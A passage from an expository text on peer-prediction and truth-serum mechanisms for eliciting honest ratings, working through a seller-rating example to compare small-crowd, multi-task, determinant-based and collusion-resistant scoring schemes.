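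The independence assumption can fail through bad luck. A buyer whose parcel went astray because they typed the wrong address has had a bad trade but learned nothing about the seller. They still think the odds are even, so they also do better by reporting "satisfied." Conversely, a satisfied buyer who knows that a postal strike has delayed everyone else's parcels expects complaints to be surprisingly common, and earns more by complaining.

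Differences in taste or in how raters use the rating scale also cause problems. Radanovic and Faltings (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals*, observe that comparing reports makes no sense if raters interpret the question differently. The incentives, however, depend on whether raters *believe* that others are comparable to themselves, even if that belief is wrong.

The method needs a large crowd, but many sellers have only a few ratings. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014, a corrected version of a 2012 conference paper) gives an example with three raters in which honesty scores −0.45 and lying scores +0.30. The method fails in the same way in the seller example. Prelec's version for finite groups leaves out the rater and one other person when it computes the shares, and adds one imaginary report of each answer to avoid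 shares of zero. With three buyers, only one real report remains, so the share of dissatisfied buyers comes out as either 1/3 or 2/3. The matching forecasts are both lower, at 0.29 and 0.46, so a complaint looks surprisingly common either way, and all three buyers do best to complain.

With these numbers, honest praise earns a higher expected score than lying once there are seven buyers, if the others rate and forecast honestly. The threshold depends on the prior, which the center doesn't know, so it can't tell whether it has enough raters. The score's penalties are also unlimited, as they are under the logarithmic rule.

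### A version for three raters

Witkowski and Parkes repair the small-crowd problem for questions with two answers. Their Robust Bayesian Truth Serum collects the same two reports. Code "satisfied" as 1 and "dissatisfied" as 0, and use the quadratic rule in the form

$$R_q(y, 1) = 2y - y^2, \qquad R_q(y, 0) = 1 - y^2,$$

where $y$ is the forecast probability of "satisfied." To score rater $i$, the center takes a forecast $y_j$ from a second rater and a rating $x_k$ from a third. It moves the second rater's forecast up if $i$ was satisfied and down if not:

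$$y'_i = \begin{cases} y_j + \delta & \text{if } x_i = 1 \\ y_j - \delta & \text{if } x_i = 0 \end{cases} \qquad \text{with } \delta = \min(y_j,\, 1 - y_j).$$

The score is $R_q(y'_i, x_k) + R_q(y_i, x_k)$. The first term rewards the rating and the second rewards $i$'s own forecast.

The proof relies on a special property of the quadratic rule. A forecaster who believes $p$ but has to submit $y$ loses $(p-y)^2$ on average, so they prefer the available forecast closest to their belief. Suppose the second buyer was satisfied and forecast 0.71. If rater $i$ knew this, their own belief would be 0.76 after a good trade and 0.59 after a bad one. The two shifted forecasts are equally far from 0.71, so the higher one is closer to 0.76 and the lower one to 0.59. If the second buyer was dissatisfied, their forecast of 0.54 again lies between rater $i$'s two possible beliefs, 0.59 and 0.48. Honesty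 is best in both cases, so rater $i$ doesn't need to know which one applies.

In the seller example, a dissatisfied buyer expects a score of 0.66 for an honest rating and 0.54 for a false one, while a satisfied buyer expects 0.71 for an honest rating and 0.64 for a false one. The total score is always between 0 and 2, so no buyer has to pay the center. The center can also score buyers in groups of three and publish each group's ratings at once, whereas the original method requires all reports to stay secret until the end.

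The center has to pay more when it doesn't know the prior. To outweigh a 5-dollar incentive to rate dishonestly, this formula requires payments of up to 39 dollars for the rating alone, or 27 dollars on average. A center that knows the prior can pay as little as about 7 dollars on average. The method still assumes that raters share a prior, because the second rater's forecast has to fall between the first rater's two possible beliefs.

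### More than two answers

Radanovic and Faltings extend the method to any number of answers. The center pays rater $i$ for giving the same answer as a reference rater $j$, and divides the prize by the probability that $j$ had forecast for that answer:

$$\frac{\mathbf{1}[x_j = x_i]}{y_j(x_i)} + R(y_i, x_j).$$

The numerator is 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise, and $R$ is any strictly proper scoring rule. If rater $i$ saw $s$ and answers $x$, and $j$ is honest, the first term averages $P(x \mid s)/P(x \mid x)$. This average is 1 for an honest answer. It is below 1 for every lie if $P(x \mid x) > P(x \mid s)$ whenever $s \neq x$, meaning that raters who saw $x$ assign a higher probability to another rater answering $x$ than raters who saw something else do. Radanovic and Faltings call this the self-predicting condition.

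For two buyers in the seller example, the prize is 1.41 when both report satisfaction and 2.15 when both report dissatisfaction. The second prize is 1.53 times the first, which is within the range of 1.15 to 2.47 that peer prediction required. The center can therefore set suitable prizes from the reference rater's forecast without knowing the prior. But prizes can become very large, since matching on an answer that the reference rater thought 1% likely pays 100.

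The condition always holds in the two-type seller example, but star ratings can violate it. Suppose a seller is equally likely to be good or poor. Good sellers get three, four and five stars from 10%, 60% and 30% of their buyers, and poor sellers from 60%, 30% and 10%. A buyer who had a five-star experience is more confident that the seller is good than one who had a four-star experience, and good sellers mostly get four stars. The buyer with the five-star experience therefore estimates a 52.5% chance that the next buyer will choose four stars, while the buyer with the four-star experience estimates only 50%. As a result, someone who had a five-star experience earns 1.05 by reporting four stars and 1 by telling the truth.

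Radanovic and Faltings prove that with three or more answers, some condition of this kind is unavoidable as long as the center scores the rating and the forecast separately. In *Incentives for Truthful Information Elicitation of Continuous Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2014) they score the two together:

$$-\,\mathbf{1}\big[x_j = x_i \text{ and } D(y_i \,\|\, y_j) > \Theta\big] + R(y_i, x_j).$$

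Here $D$ measures how far apart two forecasts are, and $\Theta$ is a tolerance that the center sets. Raters who share a prior and had the same experience should make the same forecast, so the center fines a rater whose answer matches the reference rater's but whose forecast differs by more than $\Theta$. This works with two raters and any number of answers. Priors can differ somewhat, as long as raters with the same experience make closer forecasts than raters with different experiences. With a third rater for comparison, the center doesn't have to choose the tolerance.

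Raters can easily avoid the fine, however. A dissatisfied buyer can report "satisfied" and copy a satisfied buyer's forecast of 0.71. With the quadratic rule, this lowers the buyer's score for forecast accuracy by 0.06, no more than the buyer would lose by lying under peer prediction with the same rule. Different priors are also a problem when signals are continuous, as with air-quality readings, because two people with different priors can see different things and end up with the same forecast. Radanovic and Faltings prove that no scheme using only an answer and a forecast can guarantee honesty in that case.

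### Asking before and after the experience

A center can drop the common prior altogether if it can reach raters early enough. In *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, Witkowski and Parkes ask each buyer to forecast the next buyer's satisfaction twice, once before the goods arrive and once after. If the forecast rises, the center infers that the buyer was satisfied, and if it falls, dissatisfied. With $y_i$ and $y'_i$ for the two forecasts, and $x_j$ for the rating inferred from another buyer's forecasts, the score is

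$$R(y_i, x_j) + R(y'_i, x_j).$$

This distinguishes the two buyers, which was impossible from ratings alone. Both end up at 54%, but the dissatisfied buyer started at 65% and the satisfied one at 50%. Buyers don't need to share a prior or know what others believe, as long as each thinks that a good experience makes the next one more likely.

The scheme itself gives buyers no reason to lie, because the rating inferred from their forecasts doesn't affect their score. But it does little to counter outside incentives such as bribes. A dissatisfied buyer who wants to appear satisfied only has to raise the second forecast from 0.54 to just above 0.65. With $R_q$, this lowers the buyer's expected score by about 0.013, so the scheme would have to pay up to 383 dollars for the second forecast to outweigh a 5-dollar bribe.

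Another version in the same paper replaces the second forecast with an ordinary rating. The center mixes the rating into the earlier forecast and scores the result:

$$R_q\big((1 - 2\delta)\,y_i + 2\delta\, x_i,\; x_j\big).$$

In the seller example with $\delta = 0.1$, the mixture is 0.72 after a satisfied report and 0.52 after a dissatisfied one. These are close to the buyers' real beliefs of 0.71 and 0.54, although the center knows nothing about seller types. Hiding a bad trade now lowers a buyer's expected score by 0.034, so the largest payment needed to outweigh the bribe falls to about 148 dollars.

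The center must keep $\delta$ no larger than the gap between a satisfied and a dissatisfied buyer's beliefs, and must avoid exactly one half, where the earlier forecast drops out. That gap is 0.18 for a new seller but only about 0.04 after five satisfied ratings in a row, so a $\delta$ that works at first can later become too large. The center must also collect the forecast before the rater forms an opinion. A shop can do this by asking for a forecast at checkout and a rating after delivery, but people who answer an opinion poll already hold their opinions when the pollster reaches them.

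### Honest answers and correct answers

All these schemes pay people to report what they saw or believe, but honest reports can still be wrong. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) use the same two reports to pick the correct answer. They choose the answer that more people give than the crowd forecast on average. For example, most people they asked wrongly said that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose that 60% of people would say so if it were false and 90% if it were true. People who know both figures, but not which case they are in, forecast something in between, as *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) proves for two possible answers. The actual 60% is below the forecast, so the "surprisingly popular" answer is "no", which is correct. Across 490 questions, this rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting, with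 a larger gain on state capitals (48%) than on general knowledge (14%). The rule can't correct for evidence that misleads everyone. It also assumes honest reports, so Prelec and colleagues suggest adding truth-serum payments where people might try to manipulate the result. Forecasting also gets harder when there are many possible answers. Ranking five items would mean forecasting the shares of 120 possible orderings, so *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) develops a version that works with partial votes and forecasts.

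## Can a lazy or dishonest crowd earn as much as an honest one?

Under most of the schemes described so far, a lazy or dishonest crowd can earn as much as an honest one, or more. Those schemes make honesty the best response to honest raters, but they don't prevent a crowd from settling on another way of reporting. Suppose every buyer in the seller example always reports "satisfied," and the center pays by the logarithmic rule. A buyer who goes along with this scores −0.34, while one who complains scores −0.62. Nobody gains by being the only one to change, so this is an equilibrium. It is uninformative because the reports are the same whatever the seller is like.

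Honest buyers earn less. Two buyers of the same seller are both satisfied 46.25% of the time and both dissatisfied 16.25% of the time, and each of the two ways of disagreeing has a probability of 18.75%. The average score for honesty is therefore

$$0.4625(-0.340) + 0.1875(-1.243) + 0.1875(-0.624) + 0.1625(-0.767) \approx -0.63.$$

In the version with a 5-dollar temptation and no negative payments, honest buyers earn 44 dollars per rating, while buyers who praise everything earn 65.50 dollars without having to open the parcel.

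### Seven ways to settle down

*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* classifies every equilibrium of peer prediction with two possible reports, and proves that there are always between seven and nine. With the logarithmic rule, the seller example has seven:

| What buyers do | Average score |
|---|---|
| Everyone reports "satisfied" | −0.340 |
| Satisfied buyers are honest, and dissatisfied ones report "satisfied" 20% of the time | −0.595 |
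| Everyone is honest | −0.632 |
| Dissatisfied buyers report "satisfied," and satisfied ones do so 47% of the time | −0.648 |
| Everyone reports "satisfied" 63% of the time, whatever happened | −0.678 |
| Dissatisfied buyers are honest, and satisfied ones report "satisfied" 88% of the time | −0.685 |
| Everyone reports "dissatisfied" | −0.767 |

The second row is a tipping point. If more than about 20% of dissatisfied buyers give false praise, the rest do better by joining them, and the crowd moves toward constant praise. That much false praise is plausible, judging by the gap between private and public ratings that Filippas and colleagues found on a labor platform.

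An outside reward for lying lowers the threshold. If the center scales the payments so that they only just offset a $5 gain from lying, any false praise is enough to tip the crowd into lying. Doubling the scale raises the threshold to about 10%.

### Why two raters are not enough

A different scoring rule can't solve the problem when the center compares only two raters. Write $h(r, r')$ for the payment to a rater who reports $r$ when the reference rater reports $r'$, with S for "satisfied" and D for "dissatisfied." Let

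$$a = h(S,S) - h(D,S) \quad\text{and}\quad b = h(D,D) - h(S,D)$$

be the gains from matching each report. Both must be positive if honesty is to be a strict equilibrium. If $H$ is the average payment for honesty, the probabilities above give

$$0.65\,h(S,S) + 0.35\,h(D,D) - H = 0.1875\,(a+b).$$

The first two terms are a weighted average of what buyers earn from constant praise and from constant complaint. That average is higher than $H$, so at least one of the two pays more than honesty. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) credits the general result for two raters and two answers to a 2005 paper by Jurca and Faltings.

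Stronger incentives make the problem worse. To offset a 5-dollar temptation, $a+b$ must be at least 28 dollars, so the two uninformative equilibria pay at least 5.33 dollars more than honesty on this weighted average. Under the cheapest payments from the linear program, buyers earn about 7 dollars on average if they are honest, but would earn 20.23 dollars each if they all agreed to complain.

### Making honesty pay best with one rated item

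With more raters, the center can make honesty the best-paid equilibrium. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* shows how to do this in two steps.

The center first adjusts the prizes so that raters earn more in the honest equilibrium than in any other, except the two in which everyone always praises or everyone always complains. In the seller example, it can pay 1 dollar when two raters agree on a complaint, 59 cents when they agree on praise, and nothing when they disagree. A rater then earns an average of 43.7 cents in the honest equilibrium and 42.6 cents in the best partly honest one.

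Raters who always complain still earn a dollar, so the center also fines a rater whenever all the *other* raters gave the same report. Raters can't influence their own fine, so it doesn't change what they want to report. But raters in a crowd that always gives the same report pay the fine every time, while honest raters pay it only when the others all happen to have had the same experience.

With few raters, that coincidence is common, so honest raters are often fined too. In the seller example, the scheme needs at least 22 raters, and with 22 raters and a fine of about 60 cents, honesty pays only a tenth of a cent more. By the paper's calculations, no more than 30 raters are needed when a product's satisfaction rate is anywhere from 50% to 90%.

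Like ordinary peer prediction, the scheme makes the demanding assumption that the center knows the common prior. The proof covers only two possible reports. Satisfaction and dissatisfaction also cannot be equally likely beforehand, for reasons related to inverted reports.

### The truth serum and the lazy crowd

The Bayesian truth serum doesn't pay a lazy crowd more than an honest one, but its basic form doesn't pay it less either. Suppose buyers ignore their trades, independently report "satisfied" with probability 0.65, and forecast that 65% of the others will report "satisfied". In a large crowd, each answer is exactly as common as predicted, so every information score and every prediction score is zero. No buyer can score higher by changing only their own answer or forecast.

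When the two scores have equal weight, all raters' scores sum to zero, so honest buyers also average zero. Buyers who have to spend time inspecting their purchases are therefore better off in the lazy crowd.

The center can correct this by giving the prediction score less weight. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, show that the average information score is at least as high under honesty as in any other equilibrium. In every equilibrium, the average prediction score is the same number with a minus sign, so a rater earns on average

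$$(1-\alpha) \times \text{average information score}.$$

With $\alpha$ below 1, the honest equilibrium therefore pays at least as much as any other. In the seller example, honest buyers have an average information score of 0.077, and the coin-tossers have zero. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and payments large enough to offset a 5-dollar temptation, honest buyers earn about 57 cents more per rating. The proof assumes an infinite crowd and doesn't rule out another equilibrium that pays the same as honesty.

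### Why inverted reports look honest

If the center doesn't know the prior, it can't avoid one tie in earnings between an honest crowd and a dishonest one. Suppose that all buyers report the opposite of what they experienced. Good sellers then get "satisfied" reports from 15% of their buyers, and poor sellers get them from 55%.

In a second hypothetical market, half of the sellers satisfy 55% of their buyers and the other half satisfy 15%. Honest reports from this market look exactly like inverted reports from the first, and vice versa. A payment rule that uses only the reports must pay the same for identical data, so it cannot favor honesty in both markets. If it paid more for honesty than for inversion in the first, it would pay more for inversion than for honesty in the second.

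The same argument applies to any relabeling, such as swapping three stars with five. Kong and Schoenebeck conclude that a center without prior knowledge can at best make honesty pay more than every strategy except relabeling.

If the center knows that most buyers in a market are satisfied, it can recognize inverted reports by the number of complaints. Under the original peer-prediction method with the logarithmic rule, inversion isn't an equilibrium in the seller example. If the others inverted their reports, a dissatisfied buyer would expect 46% of them to report "satisfied," but claiming satisfaction earns more than reporting dissatisfaction only above 63%.

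Shnayder and colleagues doubt that relabeling matters much in practice, because raters would have to coordinate on it and would gain nothing. That seems right if payment is the raters' only motive, but raters who collude to promote or damage a seller have other reasons to lie. Constant praise is the more serious problem because it saves effort and raters can arrive at it without talking to each other.

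### Comparing ratings of different items

A multi-task mechanism uses each rater's reports on several items to distinguish real agreement from habit. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed one for two-answer questions in 2013. In the version that Shnayder and colleagues describe, the center needs two raters and at least three items:

1. It picks an item that both raters have rated, and pays each of them 1 if they agree on it.
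2. It picks a second item rated by the first rater and a third item rated by the second.
3. It subtracts 1 if the first rater's report on the second item is the same as the second rater's report on the third.

Raters must not know which items the center will use for the reward and which for the penalty. If both always report "satisfied," they earn 1 for agreeing on the shared item and lose 1 because their reports on two different items also match, so they earn nothing. The expected payment is also zero if only one rater ignores the items, even if the other is honest.

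Honest raters agree more often when they rate the same seller than when they rate different sellers. In the seller example, the probabilities of agreement are $0.4625 + 0.1625 = 0.625$ and $0.65^2 + 0.35^2 = 0.545$, respectively, so honest raters earn $0.625 - 0.545 = 0.08$ on average.

Partial lying now lowers the average payment too. If everyone hides a fraction $x$ of their bad trades, the average payment is $0.08(1-x)^2$, so hiding 20% of them reduces it from 0.08 to about 0.05. Under ordinary peer prediction, the same behavior raised everyone's score.

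The center can score a single rating by comparing it with the other rater's reports on the same seller and on a different one. A dissatisfied buyer then expects $0.464 - 0.35 = +0.114$ from complaining and $0.536 - 0.65 = -0.114$ from falsely reporting satisfaction. The center must multiply the payments by about 22 to offset a 5-dollar temptation to lie. The average payment is then only 1.75 dollars, but a single comparison can cost a buyer 22 dollars. The center can avoid charging buyers by adding a constant to the payments, but this makes the scheme much more expensive.

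The center doesn't need to know the prior for this if it has ratings of several items, as *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (Zheng, Yu and Chen, 2021) explains. In the earlier example, a dissatisfied buyer in one market and a satisfied buyer in another both gave the next buyer a 54% chance of being satisfied. Ratings of other sellers reveal the overall satisfaction rate, which is 65% in the first market and 50% in the second. The dissatisfied buyer's estimate is therefore below their market's rate, while the satisfied buyer's is above theirs. The center in effect compares each rater's belief with the local average instead of a fixed threshold.

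### Star ratings and Correlated Agreement

With more than two answers, paying only for exact agreement can reward lies again. The relevant quantity is how much more often two answers occur together than they would by chance:

$$\Delta_{ij} = P(i,j) - P(i)\,P(j),$$

where $P(i,j)$ is the probability that one rater sees $i$ and the other sees $j$ on the same item. Honest raters earn the sum of the diagonal entries $\Delta_{ii}$. This is the best they can do if seeing one answer makes every other answer less likely for the other rater, a condition that Shnayder and colleagues call categorical. It may hold for a question such as whether an animal in a photo is swimming, flying or walking.

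Star ratings usually violate this condition. In the earlier example with three star levels and two types of seller, the values of $\Delta$ are:

| | Three stars | Four stars | Five stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three stars | +0.0625 | −0.0375 | −0.0250 |
| Four stars | −0.0375 | +0.0225 | +0.0150 |
| Five stars | −0.0250 | +0.0150 | +0.0100 |

Honest raters earn 0.095, the sum of the diagonal. If all raters report four stars whenever they mean five, they also collect the two off-diagonal entries of 0.015 and earn 0.125.

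Shnayder and colleagues checked how common the problem is, using 325,523 grades that students gave one another on a large online-course platform. The grades covered 104 questions from 17 courses. The categorical condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with four or five. The researchers acknowledge that their check assumes the students graded honestly.

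The alternative, Correlated Agreement, counts two reports as matching whenever $\Delta_{ij}$ is positive, so a four and a five would match in the example above. No strategy beats honesty, because honest raters collect every positive entry of $\Delta$ and none of the negative ones. Any other strategy can at best equal that total. Raters who ignore the items earn zero, because every row and column of $\Delta$ sums to zero.

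Shnayder and colleagues call this property informed truthfulness. No strategy pays more than honesty, and every strategy that ignores the items pays strictly less. Informed truthfulness is weaker than strong truthfulness, under which only relabeling the answers can pay as much as honesty. In the star example, a rater who reports four stars for every five-star experience loses nothing, because the rows for four and five have the same pattern of signs. With only two types of seller, every scale with more than two answers has this problem, because each answer is evidence for one type or the other and Correlated Agreement's payments depend only on which type the reported answer favors.

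On the course platform, about half of the questions had no two grades with the same pattern. Shnayder and colleagues prove that no scheme of this form that uses only the signs of $\Delta$ can be strongly truthful where Correlated Agreement isn't. For some distributions, no scheme of this form can be strongly truthful even if it uses the exact values of $\Delta$.

The center also has to know the signs. If it doesn't, it can divide the items into two halves, estimate the signs in each half from the reports, and use each half's estimates to score the other. Raters might try to distort the estimates, but they would gain little, since the true signs and honest reports together already give the highest possible payment. The estimates need many items, and with fewer the guarantee is only approximate.

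### Why distorting a report cannot add information

Kong and Schoenebeck find a common principle behind these schemes: pay raters according to how much their reports reveal about another rater's reports. One measure of this is Shannon's mutual information,

$$I = \sum_{i,j} P(i,j) \ln \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)},$$

which is zero when the two reports are independent. Any reporting strategy, honest or not, turns a signal into a report, possibly with some randomness. If the other rater's reports are fixed, this step can lose information about them but can't add any. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. In the seller example, the mutual information between two honest buyers' reports is 0.0152. If one of them hides half of their bad trades, it falls to 0.0059.

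The Dasgupta–Ghosh payment follows the same pattern but uses a different measure of information. When both raters are honest and their signals are positively correlated, the payment equals half the sum of the absolute values of $\Delta_{ij}$. In the seller example, all four entries have an absolute value of 0.04, so the payment is again 0.08.

The principle also explains why a lazy crowd can exploit the original peer-prediction method. Suppose the center subtracts the logarithmic score that a forecast based on the prior alone would have earned. Honest buyers then receive the mutual information, 0.0152. Buyers who always report "satisfied" receive 0.090, and those who always complain receive 0.283, although their reports reveal nothing. The center derives its forecasts by assuming everyone is honest, so it treats the lazy buyers' agreement as evidence about the seller. The truth serum avoids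 this mistake by asking raters for the forecasts, since they can account for how others actually report.

Kong and Schoenebeck also consider the effort of looking at an item. If nobody else looks, a rater who does learns nothing that helps predict the other reports, and so has no reason to look. The lazy equilibrium therefore remains, but it no longer pays more than honesty. Suppose that the center multiplies the Dasgupta–Ghosh payments by 25 dollars and that inspecting a purchase takes a dollar's worth of time. Looking earns a rater 2 dollars if the other rater looks and reports honestly, and nothing if the other rater doesn't look. Looking is therefore worthwhile only for raters who expect at least half of the others to do the same.

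Experimental results differ on how often people settle on uninformative equilibria. Shnayder and colleagues cite simulations in which agents gradually learn which strategies pay. In these simulations, honesty was considerably more stable when it was the best-paid outcome.

### The determinant mechanism

The center can't pay raters the Shannon mutual information directly, because it sees reports on only a limited number of items. No payment based on a fixed number of items has an average equal to the mutual information for every possible set of underlying probabilities. Kong and Schoenebeck therefore assume a very large number of items.

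Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, avoids this problem by using a different measure, the determinant of the table of joint probabilities. For two answers, the determinant is the product of the two probabilities of agreement minus the product of the two probabilities of disagreement. In the seller example it is

$$0.4625 \times 0.1625 - 0.1875 \times 0.1875 = 0.04.$$

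With $C$ possible answers, the center needs at least $2C$ items that both raters have rated. It splits them into two groups of at least $C$ items each. For each group, it makes a table that counts how often each pair of answers occurred, and takes the table's determinant. The payment is the product of the two determinants. In an example with 11 yes-or-no questions, the determinants are −6 and −4, so the payment is 24. Both determinants are negative because these two raters tend to disagree, but their product is positive, so the center doesn't need to know whether the raters have similar or opposite tastes.

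The proof uses the fact that the determinant of a product is the product of the determinants. A reporting strategy multiplies the table of joint probabilities by another table $T$, which contains the probability of each report given each signal. $|\det T|$ is at most 1, and equals 1 only if the rater is honest or consistently relabels the answers. If a buyer hides a fraction $x$ of their bad trades, $|\det T|$ is $1-x$, so the average payment is multiplied by $(1-x)^2$.

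Honesty is therefore a best strategy *whatever* the other raters do, not only when they are honest. If at least one rater with a related signal is honest, honesty is strictly better than any strategy except relabeling. If at least three raters give informative reports, and their errors are independent given the truth, the average payments also rank raters by the quality of their reports.

Four items are enough for yes-or-no ratings, and ten for a five-star scale. But payments based on so few items are very noisy. With four sellers, two in each group, the payment is always 1, −1 or 0, and it is 0 about 95% of the time. Honest raters receive 0.0064 on average. If inspecting four purchases takes 4 dollars' worth of time, the center has to set both the prize and the fine at 625 dollars to cover that time on average. More items reduce the noise relative to the average payment.

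*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) proves that $2C$ items is also the minimum. This holds for any payment that raters can never increase by distorting their signals, and whose average is zero when reports are independent but not in every case. Kong also cites a proof that, for yes-or-no answers and four or five items, the squared determinant is the only suitable measure, apart from its scale.

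Two other results are more discouraging. If one rater uses five stars and the other only a thumbs up or down, the rater with the longer scale must earn zero on average. And with equal-length scales of three or more answers, payments must average zero whenever the determinant is zero, even if the reports are clearly related. The determinant is zero in the star example because two types of seller don't produce enough variation for three star levels, so honest raters there would earn nothing on average for their effort.

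Kong describes a four-item scheme that meets a weaker standard but works for scales of any length. Its average payment is the sum of the squared $\Delta_{ij}$. Raters can't gain by relabeling (which earns the same as honesty), by ignoring the item or by mixing the two, but some other lies earn more than honesty. In the star example, a rater who reported four stars for every five-star experience would raise their average payment from 0.0090 to 0.0119.

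### Paying more for rare answers

The Peer Truth Serum of Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca also pays raters for matching, but it divides the prize by how common the answer is:

$$\frac{\mathbf{1}[x_i = x_j]}{P(x_i)}.$$

In the seller example, agreeing on a complaint pays $1/0.35 = 2.86$ and agreeing on praise pays $1/0.65 = 1.54$. A dissatisfied buyer expects 1.33 from an honest complaint and 0.82 from false praise. A satisfied buyer expects 1.09 from honest praise and 0.82 from a false complaint. Raters don't have to make forecasts or rate more than one item.

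A lazy crowd can earn more than an honest one if the center fixes $P$ in advance. Buyers who all complain then earn 2.86 each, compared with 1.18 for honesty. Mytsyk and colleagues classify the scheme as one in which honesty is an equilibrium but not the best-paid one, which is true of this version. If the center instead estimates $P$ from the current reports on many similar items, complaints are no longer rare when everyone complains, and the prize for matching falls to 1, less than the 1.18 that honesty still earns. According to Shnayder and colleagues, the 2016 version of the scheme makes honesty the best-paid equilibrium when the population is large enough for such estimates.

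The scheme also needs the self-predicting condition, which fails in the star example. Someone who had a four-star experience expects to earn 1.11 from reporting four stars and 1.17 from reporting five. Five-star ratings are rare enough that the larger prize for matching one outweighs the lower chance of a match.

### What the items and raters must be like

All the multi-task schemes need items that look alike to raters before they inspect them. If half of the sellers visibly deal in used goods, raters can report "dissatisfied" for those and "satisfied" for the rest without checking anything. They would always agree on the same seller but agree on different sellers only half of the time, so they would earn 0.5 instead of the 0.08 they would earn by reporting honestly. Raters can use any easily observed feature in this way. The center can respond by comparing sellers only within the same category,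 but then it needs enough ratings in each category.

The proofs also assume that a rater treats all items the same way. For the Dasgupta–Ghosh scheme and Correlated Agreement, giving each rater the items in an independent random order is enough to justify this assumption. Shnayder and colleagues show that varying one's strategy from item to item then has the same average payoff as using the average strategy throughout. This argument doesn't work for the determinant mechanism, whose payment multiplies results from different items. Kong cites a 2026 proof that honesty is still a best response under that mechanism, even if a rater can consider all the items together when choosing a strategy, as long as the other raters each follow one rule throughout. A marketplace can't fully control the order of items, because buyers choose which sellers to trade with and when.

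Raters don't need a common prior, though, and they can differ in ability. Correlated Agreement requires only that the signs of $\Delta$ be the same for every pair of raters.

Zheng and colleagues prove that a center cannot make honesty *strictly* better than every alternative, even when the other raters are honest, if it considers it possible that either of two situations holds and they differ only in what one rater's labels mean. Suppose that a rater uses one label mostly when a peer reports "high" and another mostly when the peer reports "low." The center must already know that the first label means "high." If the rater might instead have tastes opposite to the peer's, the same data could come from an honest rater with opposite tastes or from a rater with similar tastes who inverts every report. The Dasgupta–Ghosh scheme rules out opposite tastes by assuming positive correlation. The determinant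 mechanism makes no such assumption, so a single rater who inverts every report earns as much as an honest one.

Zheng and colleagues also give an exact test for whether schemes that pay for each rating separately, as Correlated Agreement does, can work. For any overall distribution of the other raters' reports, the beliefs that go with different honest answers must fall into separate regions with straight boundaries. The boundaries may move as that distribution changes, but only in ways the center can calculate from the ratings of other items. If two answers could go with the same belief under the same distribution, no such scheme works.

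The test also limits which questions a center can ask. Suppose it wants two raters to estimate how many days late a seller usually delivers. Suppose also that their signals are independent given the truth, and that the center doesn't know exactly how accurate they are. If there are more than two possible delays, no scheme that pays for each report separately can make reporting an honest average strictly optimal. The center would have to ask for the probability of each possible delay and calculate the average itself.

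## What happens when raters collude or control several accounts?

Raters can all end up giving constant praise without planning to, but some raters and sellers do it deliberately. In *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, Jurca and Faltings (2009) cite press reports of authors who wrote fake Amazon reviews to promote their own books or criticize competing ones, and of fake hotel reviews on TripAdvisor. Paying for ratings gives people another reason to coordinate, because raters can earn more from the center by matching their reports.

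Raters who agree on what to report each keep their own payment, so the agreement holds only if each of them gains. If they make a plan before trading, they know how the others will report, and if they talk afterward, they also know how the others' trades went. Such a plan can spread with very little organization. The ESP Game, for example, paired strangers online and gave them points when both typed the same label for an image. Jurca and Faltings point out that players could all agree to type "the," and that a popular blog could spread the idea.

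Sybil accounts belong to one party that poses as several independent raters. That party knows what all its accounts will report and cares only about their combined earnings, so it can let one account lose money if another gains more. Some of the accounts may never have traded with the seller.

A seller who buys ratings wants future sales and usually knows how good the service is. The bribed buyers keep both the bribe and the center's payment, and they don't need to know who else took a bribe. A bribe works if it exceeds what the buyer expects to lose by lying, and that loss shrinks as other raters become less honest.

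### How a fifth of the accounts can sway the rest

Fake accounts can push a crowd past the tipping point described earlier. Suppose that a share $f$ of the possible reference raters always report "satisfied" and the others are honest. A dissatisfied buyer gives an honest reference rater a 0.536 chance of being satisfied, so the total chance of a "satisfied" report is

$$q = f + (1-f) \times 0.536.$$

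Under the logarithmic rule, false praise earns this buyer more than an honest complaint if

$$q \ln 0.712 + (1-q) \ln 0.288 > q \ln 0.536 + (1-q) \ln 0.464.$$

Solving for $q$ gives

$$q > \frac{\ln(0.464/0.288)}{\ln(0.464/0.288) + \ln(0.712/0.536)} \approx \frac{0.476}{0.476+0.284} \approx 0.626,$$

and therefore

$$f > \frac{0.6264 - 0.5357}{1 - 0.5357} \approx 0.195.$$

One party that holds a fifth of the accounts can therefore make it profitable for other raters to lie. For example, if a bad seller has 100 raters and 20 are fake accounts that report "satisfied", the fakes alone raise the share of "satisfied" reports from 45% to 56%. If the 80 real buyers know about the fakes and care only about their payments, the dissatisfied ones also report "satisfied", and the share reaches 100%. They switch because they believe the fakes exist, so a convincing rumor of fake accounts would work as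 well as the accounts themselves.

A rival who wants to damage the seller needs fewer accounts. Once about 12% of the accounts always complain, satisfied buyers do better to complain too. Sellers with a good record can also silence critics more easily. After five satisfied ratings in a row, constant praise from about 11% of the accounts is enough to do so.

Bribes get cheaper in the same way. At a scale of about 73, a seller has to pay a dissatisfied buyer $5 to lie. If the buyer believes that a tenth of the other raters always give praise, the seller only has to pay about $2.40. If the buyer believes that a fifth do, the seller doesn't have to pay anything.

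The share of fake accounts is hard to find out, but a center that knew it could include it in its forecasts, and honest ratings would again earn more on average than dishonest ones. If a fifth of the accounts were fake, the center would have to raise the scale from about 73 to about 100 to outweigh a 5-dollar bribe.

The Bayesian truth serum is easier to sway, because fake accounts can also submit false forecasts. If they all report "satisfied" but forecast that only 1% of raters will do so, they lower the average forecast and make praise look surprisingly common. In a large crowd, a dissatisfied buyer then earns more by giving false praise than by being honest once about 6% of the accounts are fake. The attacker loses money on the false forecasts, however, because they earn poor prediction scores. With $\alpha = 1$ and a scale of 15, each fake account loses about 23 dollars when rating a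 poor seller.

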